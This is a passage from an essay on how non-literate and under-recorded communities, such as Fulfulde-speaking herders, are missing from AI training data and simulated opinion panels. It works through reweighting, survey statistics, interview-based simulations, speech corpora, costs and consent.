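I(speakers' views; translation) ≤ I(speakers' views; source text and translator's training text).

Processing a text can lose information about a Fulfulde-speaking herder, but it can't create any. For example, an American's essay on wills still expresses an American's opinion, even in a perfect Fulfulde translation.

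Synthetic text can make existing information easier for a model to use. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained Igbo customs better when asked partly in Igbo than in English, so a program that rewrote Igbo sources in English might close some of that gap. According to Idahl and colleagues, a corpus called FineTranslations already contains English translations from more than 500 languages. A similar corpus could help a model use the nephew's page when it simulates a discussion in English. However, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), translated text tends to flatten idioms and cultural references.

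Translating text into small languages carries the opposite risk, because the translations can greatly outnumber the original texts in those languages. Idahl and colleagues' translated corpus has 182 times as many Maltese tokens as the largest comparable collection of web text. If a developer pooled the two without reweighting, about 0.5% of the model's Maltese training text would come from Maltese web pages. The English source text is also weighted toward factual, formal writing over oral and dialectal text. A model trained on this mixture would probably write better Maltese, but it might also attribute more of the opinions on English-language websites to Maltese people.

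### The same authors, read more often

Giving small languages extra weight is still worthwhile. A model that barely understands Fulfulde can learn little from the nephew's page, and would misunderstand the herder if she spoke to it. Extra weight, a sensible limit on repeated text and enough model capacity can all reduce that problem, and developers can provide all three without visiting her.

But sampling a language more often only repeats the same texts. Suppose scripture makes up 70% of the Fulfulde collection, a broadcaster's news 25%, and everything else, including the nephew's page, 5%. If a developer draws Fulfulde 580 times as often, those shares stay the same, and even a perfect model of the collection would still produce mostly text that resembles translated scripture. A developer could also reweight the sources within each language. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) did this for speech recognition,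 applying the sampling formula to collections as well as to languages, and got its best results on low-resource languages when sampling was uniform at both levels. For text, this would give the nephew's page more influence, including any errors in his account of what the elders said.

The formula also treats the language as the unit of fairness. Chung and colleagues suggest counting each speaker equally instead, which can give quite different weights. English has about 100 times as many speakers as Assamese, so at a = 0.3 Assamese gets more than six times as much training per speaker as English. At a = 0.5 the two are nearly equal. Neither rule distinguishes speakers who write from those who don't, so changing the weight of Spanish will not add anything that a non-literate woman in Mexico has said.

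For an unwritten language, n is zero, and so is n raised to any positive power a. At a = 0, the developer can reserve an equal share for each of the 2,990 languages that Ethnologue lists as likely unwritten, but there is no text to sample.

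## Giving under-recorded people more weight in the simulation

A developer with no more Fulfulde text to train on can still give Fulfulde-speaking herders more weight later, when simulated people deliberate and vote. If herders are 10% of a district but only 1% of its simulated participants, the developer can count each of their votes ten times or simulate more herders. Pollsters have long made similar adjustments with real respondents, so statisticians know a good deal about when they work.

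### Weighting each group by its size

The usual method is post-stratification. A pollster divides the population into groups, estimates each group's view from the members she has reached, and weights each estimate by the group's share of the population:

estimate = W₁ȳ₁ + W₂ȳ₂ + …,

where W is a group's share and ȳ is the average among its recorded members.

Suppose a district of 900 farmers and 100 herders faces the proposal to plough up the cattle corridor. All the farmers are on record, and 60% of them support it. Only 10 of the herders are on record. These ten went to school and now work in town, and 8 of them support the proposal. Of the other 90 herders, 27 support it.

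| Measure | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| True support | (540 + 8 + 27) ÷ 1,000 | 57.5% |
| Raw record | (540 + 8) ÷ 910 | 60.2% |
| Post-stratified | 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% | 62.0% |

Reweighting makes the estimate worse because it treats ten unusual herders as representative of ninety others. The earlier formula for the error from leaving out people who don't write also applies inside a group. If r is the group's recorded share, the bias is (1 − r) times the difference between its recorded and unrecorded members. For the herders this is 0.9 × 50, or 45 points, so their estimated support is 80% when it is really 35%. They are a tenth of the district, so the district total is off by 4.5 points.

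If the ten had been typical of herders, 3 of them would have supported the proposal. The raw record would then give 59.7%, and post-stratification would give exactly 57%, the true level of support. Post-stratification brings the estimate closer to the truth if one to five of the ten are supporters, and moves it further away if seven or more are. The pollster can't tell from the record which case she is in, because the other 90 herders aren't in it.

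Weighting a group's opinions also requires knowing the group's size. Nigeria's 2006 census had no question about ethnicity, so anyone weighting Fulani opinion there has to start by guessing how many Fulani live in the country.

### Why some people have no weight to raise

Another method weights each recorded person by one divided by the chance that someone like them would be on record. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) describes this as one of the two main approaches in survey sampling. A farmer who is certain to be on record gets a weight of 1, and a herder with a one-in-ten chance gets 10. In Kebbi, where 3% of women had used the internet in the past year, a woman who posts online would get at least 33. The method cannot assign a weight to a woman who cannot write, because she has no chance of leaving text of her own and the calculation would divide by zero.

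Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. It requires that every kind of person have some chance of appearing in the data. The herders in the example may well have met it as a group, since any of them might have gone to school. The estimate of their opinion failed because those who favored ploughing were more likely to be on record. Reweighting also requires that, within each group, people's opinions be unrelated to whether they are on record. Dividing the groups more finely can help meet this second requirement but make the first harder to meet. If the pollster separates herders who can write from those who can't, the ten no longer distort the estimate for those who can't, but she has nobody from that group in her data.

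A lack of overlap is hard to see in a simulation because a developer can write a prompt for any kind of person. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, found that a set of simulated South Korean respondents included a group labeled as teenagers, although its source had no profiles of anyone under 19. The real survey's teenagers were 10 to 19, and the simulated group matched real 19-year-olds far better than it matched teenagers as a whole. An auditor could catch this by checking ages, but would find it harder to notice that a simulated non-literate herder was built from the opinions of herders who write.

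### What large weights do to precision

Heavy weights also make an estimate less precise, because it comes to depend on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as an effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

In the district, 900 farmers have a weight of 1 and ten herders have a weight of 10. Kish's formula gives 1,000² ÷ 1,900, or about 526, so the 910 records are about as precise as 526 equally weighted ones. If only one herder were on record, with a weight of 100, the figure would drop to about 92. The formula accounts for uneven weights but, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, not for selection bias, so the result is the same whether or not the ten herders are typical.

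Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) is the standard remedy for small groups. A pollster first fits a model that predicts opinion from characteristics such as age, region and occupation, and then averages the predictions using census shares. The model borrows strength, which means that it pulls a small group's estimate towards those of similar groups. A simple version is

estimate = (n × own average + k × similar groups' average) ÷ (n + k),

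where n is the number of recorded members and k is larger when groups of this kind tend to agree. Suppose k is 10 and other herding peoples support such plans at 40%. The ten herders' 80% then becomes 60%, which is still far from the true 35% but much closer. If the model instead treats traders in town as the similar group, and they support the plan at 70%, the estimate is 75%. With no herders on record, it is simply whatever the similar group thinks.

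Kim measured how much borrowing helps, using a Korean survey of 8,675 people divided into 14 groups by sex and age. The questions covered media use, such as whether people watched YouTube. MRP with 100 real respondents was about as accurate as estimating each group separately from roughly 400. No simulated panel beat MRP in Kim's preregistered comparisons.

Kim also removed one group at a time, which is closer to the herder's situation. When he used the simulated panel as the starting guess for the missing group, adding more people from other groups didn't change that guess. But when he put the panel's figures into the multilevel model as another predictor, the estimates for missing groups were better than those from ordinary MRP, at every sample size with one language model and only at the smallest sizes with the other. He added this test after the main experiment, so it needs repeating.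 It is still the best evidence here that a simulation can add something about people nobody has interviewed, provided data from real people in neighboring groups is used to judge how far to trust it. The result may not carry over to a herder's values, because the study measured YouTube viewing, and Korean women in their sixties are more like women in their seventies than a columnist is like a herder.

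### How little a huge record can be worth

Pretraining text comes from so many people that its size might seem to make up for who is missing. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) showed exactly how far it does. For any set of n people out of a population of N, the error in the average is

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between holding an opinion and being on record. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded answers are accurate.

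In the district, the square root is 0.314 and σ is 0.494. The raw record is wrong by 2.7 points, so ρ is about 0.175. A random sample of about 250 people would typically be as accurate as this record of 910.

The loss is far greater with large populations. Meng estimated from a survey before the 2016 American election that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, the stated preferences of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than those of a random sample of about 400. Choosing respondents who match the population has not solved this. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied the same measure to such a poll for the 2024 election and found that the effective sample was more than 99% smaller than the actual one in the biggest states.

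Suppose a corpus recorded the opinions of half of humanity, about 4 billion people, and ρ were 0.05. By Meng's formula, it would be only as informative as a random sample of at most 400 people. A sample of 400 has a standard error of 2.5 points on an evenly divided question, which is respectable for a poll and arguably good enough for many worldwide questions. But the corpus would not help with a question that mainly concerns the other half, such as who may use their wells.

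Nobody can calculate ρ from the record alone, because the record includes nobody who went unrecorded. Election pollsters learn it once officials count the votes. There would never be such a count for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because nobody can observe what people would want if they had learned more.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the measure ignores every source of error except sampling, and that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. The paper was a reply to researchers who had used the measure to criticize large vaccination surveys. A language model has other sources of error, because it doesn't average the opinions in its training text and post-training changes its answers further.

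### Reweighting simulated people

Lisa Argyle and colleagues brought the logic of post-stratification to language models in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They called their method silicon sampling. A developer prompts a model with the backgrounds of people in a representative survey and collects its answers, so that

share giving an answer = sum over backgrounds of P(answer | background) × P.

The second factor is wrong in the training text because columnists greatly outnumber herders there. Taking it from a survey or census corrects it. The first factor still comes from the model. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 reproduced it well for American politics, where people of nearly every background have left text. But for the herders in the district, the 45-point error is in the first factor.

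A simulation can match a group's average answers and still understate how much its members differ. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT play various people and rate how each felt about 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large American election survey, but individual ratings varied less than real people's. In *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), Angelina Wang and colleagues compared four models with 3,200 people of 16 demographic identities. They argue that the models misportray groups and also flatten them, making members seem more alike than they are.

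Part of the flattening comes from how models choose answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that correctly described a 70–30 split between two answers but, when asked 200 times to give one answer, gave the majority answer every time. A pollster can avoid this problem by asking for the split, but that isn't enough for a simulated assembly, which needs individual members who disagree.

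Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested the whole method, using Claude Opus 4.6 to create a "digital twin" of each real respondent in three American surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that giving every person a twin let the researchers apply survey weights to the simulated sample, so the mix of backgrounds was about right. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results still differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points. The average difference was 12.5 points for white Americans and 15.1 for black Americans, although some of that gap may be noise, because the surveys reached fewer black respondents.

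The twins also agreed with one another far too much. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of them thought China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans.

By contrast, simulations exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared how much people's backgrounds explain their answers in real surveys and in simulations. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation among simulated Americans. The four models typically made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and the bigger models were no better. Simulated herders therefore tend to resemble stereotypes, differing too little from each other and too much from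 farmers.

Even the choice of groups can change the result. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), Li, Li and Qiu asked models about people described by sex alone, then by sex and race, and so on through education and religion. The models' answers for the smaller groups did not add up to their answers for the larger ones, as they always do in a real survey. A developer who reweights by sex and religion can therefore get a different total from one who reweights by sex alone, even with the same model and question.

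### Tests outside rich countries

Chen and colleagues also simulated people from 63 countries in the World Values Survey. They compared the models with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people of the same country, age, sex, schooling and type of settlement. The models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table and its more elaborate variants. The comparison favors the table, which needs survey answers from each kind of person and so can't be used for people nobody has surveyed.

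Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, tested how many real people it takes to be more accurate than a simulation. They put economic questions from the World Values Survey to six models simulating people in Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. One randomly chosen real respondent came closer to the true average than the simulation in 47.5% of cases. Samples of two did so in 60.8% of cases, and samples of sixteen in more than 86%. Most of the skewed samples also did better than the simulation, including one of three upper-class people who had only been to primary school. This is encouraging for anyone who can speak to a handful of herders, but the ten herders in the example were real too, so it matters how the interviewer finds them.

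According to Ivetta and colleagues, a study by Qu and Wang found that ChatGPT was more accurate for Western, English-speaking and developed countries, and that its accuracy varied with education and social class. Another study, by Boelaert and colleagues, found errors that changed from topic to topic without consistently favoring any group. If Boelaert and colleagues are right, no fixed set of weights can correct the errors, because a group that needs a larger weight for questions about inheritance may need a smaller one for questions about taxes.

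Describing people more fully helps. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of a European survey in which naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), agents given a person's earlier survey answers along with demographic facts varied more than agents given only the demographic facts. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that grouping people by values inferred from their own judgments predicted their other judgments far better than grouping them by demographics. This supports Leike's preference for life stories over labels. All of these methods except naming the country need evidence from the person, as do agents built from interviews.

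No published study seems to have tested how well models simulate non-literate people's opinions. To test this, researchers could use the World Values Survey and Afrobarometer, which covered 39 African countries in a recent round. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for simulated behavior, already includes 213 Afrobarometer questions. But survey answers are an imperfect standard for comparison. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) notes that people with little schooling are consistently the least well measured in poorer countries, and that those who read poorly often misunderstand survey questions.

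Pew's digital twins struggled to imitate the gaps in Americans' knowledge, and such a test might find that models struggle more with people who never went to school. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins correctly answered that the First Amendment protects freedom of the press, compared with 52% of real Americans, even though the researchers had told the twins they could realistically be ignorant or mistaken. On opinion questions that allowed it, the twins answered "not sure" 4% of the time, compared with 16% for real people.

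### When more weight does more harm

A simulated group's error enters the total in proportion to its weight. Suppose the farmers' average is F and the model has it right. The herders' true average is H, the model's estimate of it is off by e, their share of the population is W, and the developer gives them a weight of w. The total is then wrong by

(W − w) × (F − H) + w × e.

Raising w reduces the first term, the error from neglecting the herders, and increases the second, the error from misrepresenting them. Leaving the herders out (w = 0) removes the second error, and giving them full weight (w = W) removes the first. Full weight is therefore more accurate than leaving them out only if e is smaller than the real difference between the two groups. In the district, e is 45 points and the groups differ by 25, so leaving the herders out would have given 60%, closer to the true 57.5% than the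 reweighted 62%.

Giving under-recorded people more weight can make a simulation less accurate if the model exaggerates how much they differ from other groups. If 60% of farmers and 50% of herders support a plan, a model that triples the gap puts herders' support at 30%. If herders are a tenth of the population and farmers the rest, leaving herders out makes total support 1 point too high, while counting them at full weight makes it 2 points too low.

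None of this is a reason to ignore the herders. A developer who leaves them out knows that their views are missing, and with a little real evidence she could do better than either option. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that human answers can be used to remove the bias from simulated averages, although the model still can't distinguish people with the same profile. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal minimum number of real respondents for such corrections, because the number needed depends on overlap and how much people differ, among other things.

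In a deliberation, extra weight can also mean extra seats, which help only if the simulated herders argue as real ones would. In the earlier example of six farmers and four herders, the farmers' support for the plan ended at 55 out of 100 with real herders and at 68 with herders filled in from relatives in town. By the same rule, doubling the real herders from four to eight would lower the farmers' support to 50. Doubling the filled-in herders would lower it only to about 67, because the added herders would also be willing to be persuaded instead of objecting firmly.

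### Equal persons, equal peoples or the strength of an interest

The discussion so far has assumed that each group should be weighted by its share of the population. That is a moral position, and accurate data can't show that it is right. A hypothetical region has 800 farmers, 150 herders and 50 fishers, three peoples with their own languages. Support for ploughing up the corridor is 70% among the farmers, 10% among the herders, and 80% among the fishers, who want cattle kept off the riverbank. The last column of the table shows the results if a model wrongly puts the herders' support at 55%.

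| Rule | Support with real opinions | Support with the herders misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 61.5% | 68% |
| Every people counts equally | 53% | 68% |
| Herders count five times, for their greater stake | 42% | 63% |

Counting persons equally is the most familiar rule and the closest to Yudkowsky's view that even an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but it can leave a small people losing every vote that matters to its survival. Counting peoples equally, as the UN General Assembly does with states, protects against that, but it gives a fisher sixteen times the influence of a farmer. Somebody also has to decide what a people is. The Fulani, who live in many countries, could count as one people or dozens. A people's older men may also be the ones who speak for it, in which case their wives gain nothing from the rule.

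*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) defends the third approach, arguing that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Yudkowsky's weighting by strength of preference and the quadratic voting that Leike considers are similar to this approach. The herders have a clear case for a larger say, since they would lose their livelihood. But the factor of five is a judgment, and a farmer who can't feed his children might dispute it. People asked to state their own stakes would also have a reason to exaggerate.

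Institutions often compromise between giving each person equal weight and giving each group equal weight. The European Parliament, for example, gives Malta about nine times as many seats per person as Germany. The mathematician Lionel Penrose (1946) showed that if each group sends a delegate who votes with its majority, weighting delegates by the square root of group size gives individuals roughly equal influence, provided people vote independently. A developer could use his result to set weights, but she would first have to decide that she wants individuals to have equal influence.

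How many herders to study is separate from how much they should count. In one of its surveys, Pew Research Center kept every Asian American respondent when it cut the sample to save money, then reduced their weights to match the population. A developer could likewise interview far more herders than their numbers require and still give each person one vote. The interviews matter most under the rules that favor the herders, because those rules magnify any mistake about them. If she misjudges the herders, the plan passes comfortably under all three rules, and the moral disagreement over which rule to use appears not to matter.

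## Asking people directly: speech recordings, interviews and consent

The 90 herders missing from the district's record can all talk, so a developer who listened to them could correct the 45-point error that reweighting left in place, and could learn their reasons as well as their votes. Large collections of recorded speech already exist in hundreds of languages with little text. But engineers made most of them to train speech recognition software, and the recordings often contain little about what the speakers want.

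### How engineers collect and transcribe speech

Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with transcripts. For *Omnilingual ASR*, a system that covers more than 1,600 languages, Meta paid local organizations to record speakers of several hundred languages, aiming for an hour from each of ten people per language. The organizations could choose from over 1,500 questions, such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. Speakers could skip questions or stray from them. One began by imagining life as a bird and ended by explaining how local birds nest. Staff read the questions aloud to some speakers, so people who can't read could in principle take part.

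Transcription was harder. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their own language, or had no device that could type its script, so a typist typed the transcript for them, or somebody made handwritten notes that others typed up elsewhere. The most common serious fault was a transcript that didn't match its recording, followed by transcripts that omitted or summarized parts. Meta also had other speakers check samples in 206 languages, and they found 20 with the wrong language label. The checks revealed particular problems with Arabic and Fula, the group of varieties that includes Fulfulde.

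Engineers usually report accuracy as

character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) ÷ characters in the correct transcript.

Meta's largest model has an average character error rate of 7.1% across 1,570 languages, but 18% for the 546 languages with less than ten hours of training recordings. Word error rates are higher, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google collection of about 14,100 hours of natural speech in 19 African languages, including Fulani. Local experts transcribed about 2,340 of those hours. Three recognizers trained on the transcribed part still had average word error rates of 42% to 51%. A transcript with that many errors might show that a herder is talking about a well without showing whether she is willing to share it.

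African Next Voices, a project led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria, had supplied 7,200 hours of speech recordings in 13 languages when Meta trained its system. The project ultimately aims to reach tens of thousands of hours.

Meta included only languages with an established writing system, so its method leaves out most of the languages that Ethnologue lists as likely unwritten. Engineers could instead pair recordings with translations into a written language. This wouldn't require anyone to invent a spelling, but the translator's wording would be the only text.

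### Reading aloud, describing pictures and arguing

Recording people as they read printed sentences aloud captures their accents but not their opinions, and it excludes anyone who can't read. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a new South African speech collection, reports that the most extensive earlier ones consist mainly of read speech. In MMS-Lab, an older Meta collection that covers over a thousand languages, people mostly read religious texts, so scripture dominates the recordings of many small languages as well as their written record.

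WAXAL's speakers described pictures on at least 50 topics. This method gives engineers recordings of natural grammar and pronunciation, and it works with people who can't read. But a herder shown a photograph of a market will describe it, and has no particular reason to say who should collect the fees there.

Spontaneous speech is more informative but harder for software to transcribe. In one of Meta's tests, the same model got 2.9% of characters wrong on MMS-Lab and 20.3% wrong on Meta's own recordings of spontaneous speech. The two collections also differ in languages and recording quality, so the gap isn't entirely due to the kind of speech.

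*AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,677 people in five Kenyan languages, 78% of it unscripted. The unscripted recordings average 45 to 65 seconds, so a speaker can give an opinion but nobody has time to dispute it. A collection listed in *Voice of a Continent* (2025) is closer to argument. It has more than 100 hours of radio programs, focus groups, voice messages and interviews in which farmers and agricultural advisers discuss their work.

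Recordings represent only the people who made them. ICTworks' *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), an article from the language nonprofit CLEAR Global, reports that young men and urban accents dominate existing voice collections, and that rural women may use different words. Open appeals for recordings probably add to this bias. Barker's *Africa's AI challenge* (2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models. People who hear of such an appeal and have time to answer it are unlikely to be typical Togolese.

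### Simulated people built from long interviews

Long interviews can give a model much more information about individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer speak with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked them aloud for their life stories and their views on social issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript, told it to answer as that person would, and compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

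People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. The researchers could then calculate

relative accuracy = share of her answers the model matches ÷ share of her answers she repeats.

In the first version of the study, the interview-based simulations scored 85% on this measure, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026). Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

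| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from a fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 84% |
| Simulation from a summary of the interview | 68.7% | 86% |
| Simulation from the whole interview | 69.4% | 87% |
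| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer already achieves a relative accuracy of 75%, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds. The interview closes half of the gap between that guess and a person's consistency with their own answers, and adding their other survey answers closes two-thirds.

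The short self-descriptions added almost nothing, which is a reason for caution about Leike's plan to give each simulated participant a written background. Leike wants a page or two rather than a paragraph, but a summary of the interview did nearly as well as the full transcript, so length may matter less than having an interviewer who asks about things the person would not have thought to mention. A fifth of the interview, about 24 minutes, gave most of the benefit, which is encouraging because shorter interviews would give translators much less to do.

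The interviews did not help predict behavior when money was at stake. Participants played five games, such as deciding how much to share with another player, and the simulations predicted their choices no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. A negotiation over a cattle corridor is arguably more like these games than like a survey. The simulated people were also too alike, although using interviews and survey answers together removed about half of this problem. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, which makes outside replication more important.

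### Adapting the interviews to an oral community

Park and colleagues conducted every interview in English and recruited participants online. Only 2.3% of the participants, about 24 people, had not finished high school, compared with 10.6% in the researchers' target. The study therefore gives little evidence of how well the method works for people who can't read.

Their account of how the simulations work gives a further reason for caution. The transcripts contained direct answers to only about one in ten of the survey questions, and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten more. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no boss because it was trained on a great deal of text about American life. If a herder mentions that she moved to her late husband's brother's camp, the model would need similar information about her community to infer what claim she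 has to the cattle. Interviewers would have to collect that background as well as her life story.

An AI interviewer like the one in the study would struggle in Fulfulde. The study's interviewer used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, whose large model had an average word error rate of 51% on WAXAL's languages even after further training. At that rate, many of the follow-up questions would be irrelevant. A human interviewer could manage with an interpreter, but a woman may hide her complaints about her in-laws if the interpreter is her husband's cousin. An interpreter may also tidy up what she says. Keeping the original recording would let a second interpreter from another family check a sample.

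The questions would also have to change. The American interviews included a question about experiences of arrest, whereas herders might care more about who may dig a well or sell an animal that a wife brought to the marriage. CLEAR Global wants speakers to help decide from the start what data to collect. Herders who help write the questions can raise matters that developers haven't thought of.

Some of the information the model needs only comes out in groups. Recording a gathering like the Kpelle moot would show who defers to whom. Interviewers could also ask a woman a question in private, ask it again in front of her relatives, and ask it a third time after playing her a recording of a farmer's argument. Changes in her answers would be evidence of how other people influence her. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires this evidence, and ordinary surveys don't collect it. Her private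 answers would need strict protection, since her relatives might punish her for them.

### Archives, surveys and assemblies

Oral history archives already hold thousands of long interviews. In *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding*, Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues (2025) used language models to label 92,191 sentences from 1,002 interviews about the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. On a test sample labeled by people, the best scores were 88.7% for topic and 82.9% for emotional tone. The researchers labeled each sentence separately and removed the interviewers' questions. This approach is reasonable for making an archive searchable, but a model of how people reason would need the questions and the order of the answers.

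Such archives also contain evidence about persuasion. Survivors' testimony to a government commission helped bring about the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, which gave them an apology and compensation. But archivists choose whom to record, and most narrators talk about the past. Their consent to help historians also doesn't amount to consent to become simulated participants.

Surveys can reach people archivists never chose to include. Afrobarometer's interviewers visit randomly selected homes and read the questions aloud in local languages. Adeline Delavande, Xavier Giné and David McKenzie (2011) reviewed surveys that asked people in poorer countries to show how likely they thought an event was by setting out beans or stones, and found that most could do this. Interviewers could use the same technique to ask how strongly people feel.

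Families who move with their cattle are harder to sample. Kristen Himelein, Stephanie Eckman and Siobhan Murray (2014) sampled them in Ethiopia's Afar region by choosing random points on a map and sending interviewers to find every household within a set distance of each point.

Assemblies can show how people's opinions change. James Fishkin and colleagues (2017) describe two in rural Uganda, where random samples of villagers discussed land use, resettlement and population growth. Literacy was low, so the organizers explained the issues by video. Opinions changed substantially, and the researchers could identify the reasons. However, assemblies don't represent everyone equally. Ramya Parthasarathy, Vijayendra Rao and Nethra Palaniswamy (2019) analyzed transcripts of village assemblies in Tamil Nadu, India, and found that women were less likely than men to speak, to set the topic or to get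 a relevant answer from officials.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose combining such evidence in a "Will matrix", with a row for every person and a column for every item about the future. Each cell would show how well the item fits what that person wants. An item can be a video, so people don't have to read to respond. But with eight billion rows, nearly all the cells would be empty. If software filled them in, the herder's row would again depend on other people's answers until somebody asked her directly.

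### What a few thousand interviews would cost

Talip Kilic and colleagues (2017) at the World Bank estimated that surveying households in the 78 poorest countries every three years from 2016 to 2030 would cost $692 million, excluding technical assistance. That pays for 390 surveys, five per country, at about $1.8 million per survey. If a survey covers 10,000 households, each visit costs roughly $180.

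A two-hour interview costs more. Suppose interpreting, transcribing and translating it take 15 hours of work at $20 an hour, and each person receives $60, as participants did in Park and colleagues' study for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. For 3,000 people, the total is

3,000 × ($180 + $300 + $60) = $1.62 million.

Prices have risen since 2017 and remote areas are expensive to reach, so $2 million to $3 million is probably a more realistic estimate for interviewing 3,000 people. Leike puts the cost of one good mini-public at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the interviews would cost a developer roughly as much as ten mini-publics.

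A simple random sample of 3,000 non-literate adults would usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true figure for all non-literate adults. Interviewing several people in each village would reduce travel but make the estimate less precise. By Meng's result, even a much smaller random sample can give a more accurate estimate than a slightly skewed record of billions of people.

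But 3,000 interviews spread over 300 languages would be only ten per language, too few to learn much about any one people. On an evenly divided question, the standard error would be 16 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points in every language would take 100 interviews per language, or about $16 million at the same price. The developer would also have to repeat the interviews as people changed their minds.

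### Who controls the recordings

The herder may not want to take part, or may want to help with one project and not the next. She can't read a consent form, and she may not understand one in the national language even when someone reads it to her. In parts of Mozambique, 81% of women are not literate and only 20% understand Portuguese, according to government figures cited by CLEAR Global. An interviewer can explain the project aloud and record her answer, but there is a lot to explain, including that strangers may use her words for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

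She should also know whether she can withdraw her consent later. If a simulation puts her transcript in the prompt, as Park and colleagues' does, deleting the transcript ends the simulation. If developers have trained a model on her words, deleting the recording doesn't change the model, and removing her influence may require retraining it. Developers who want to promise that people can withdraw therefore have a reason to keep interviews out of training data.

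Her consent doesn't settle everything, because her account of a quarrel may reveal her sister-in-law's affair or a story that belongs to another clan. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which address such collective interests. Under them, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide who may use it. Researchers should account for how they use the data and help communities build their own skills, and people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage. CARE complements the earlier FAIR principles, which are meant to make data easy to find and reuse but don't address who should decide how it is used.

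Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of authority to control in practice. Donavyn Coffey reported in Wired (2021) that it ran a competition in 2018 in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of labeled speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognizer, partly to transcribe decades of recordings of elders. It turned down a company that wanted to buy speech data, and declined to release its recordings under an open license because outside companies were better placed to profit from them than most Māori. Under its own license, the broadcaster is the data's guardian and any use must benefit Māori. Few communities have a broadcaster with its own engineers, but smaller ones can also run their own tools, as speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, do with their language platform.

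Other projects combine local ownership with open release. Google's African partners led the collection of WAXAL and own the recordings, but the dataset is public. Ownership gives the partners credit and lets them build on the data, but they can no longer stop anyone from using the public copies.

The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment from 2026, contains a similar tension. Its dozens of partners include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Their goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI models underrepresent to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. They promise to protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty, and also to make non-proprietary data open to every builder. A community that wants Te Hiku's terms can't have both, and the commitment doesn't specify which promise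 takes priority. The partners could also reach their goal without learning what any of those people would want an AI to do on their behalf.

### When people refuse

Some Shoshone speakers in the western United States reject any standard written form of their language. Samuel Broncho, who teaches Shoshone and belongs to the Te-Moak tribe, told Sapiens that the oral tradition respects each tribe's dialect and protects its individuality. A single spelling would probably favor one tribe's speech. For these speakers, standardizing Shoshone to include it in a text-based model would damage the dialect differences they want to keep.

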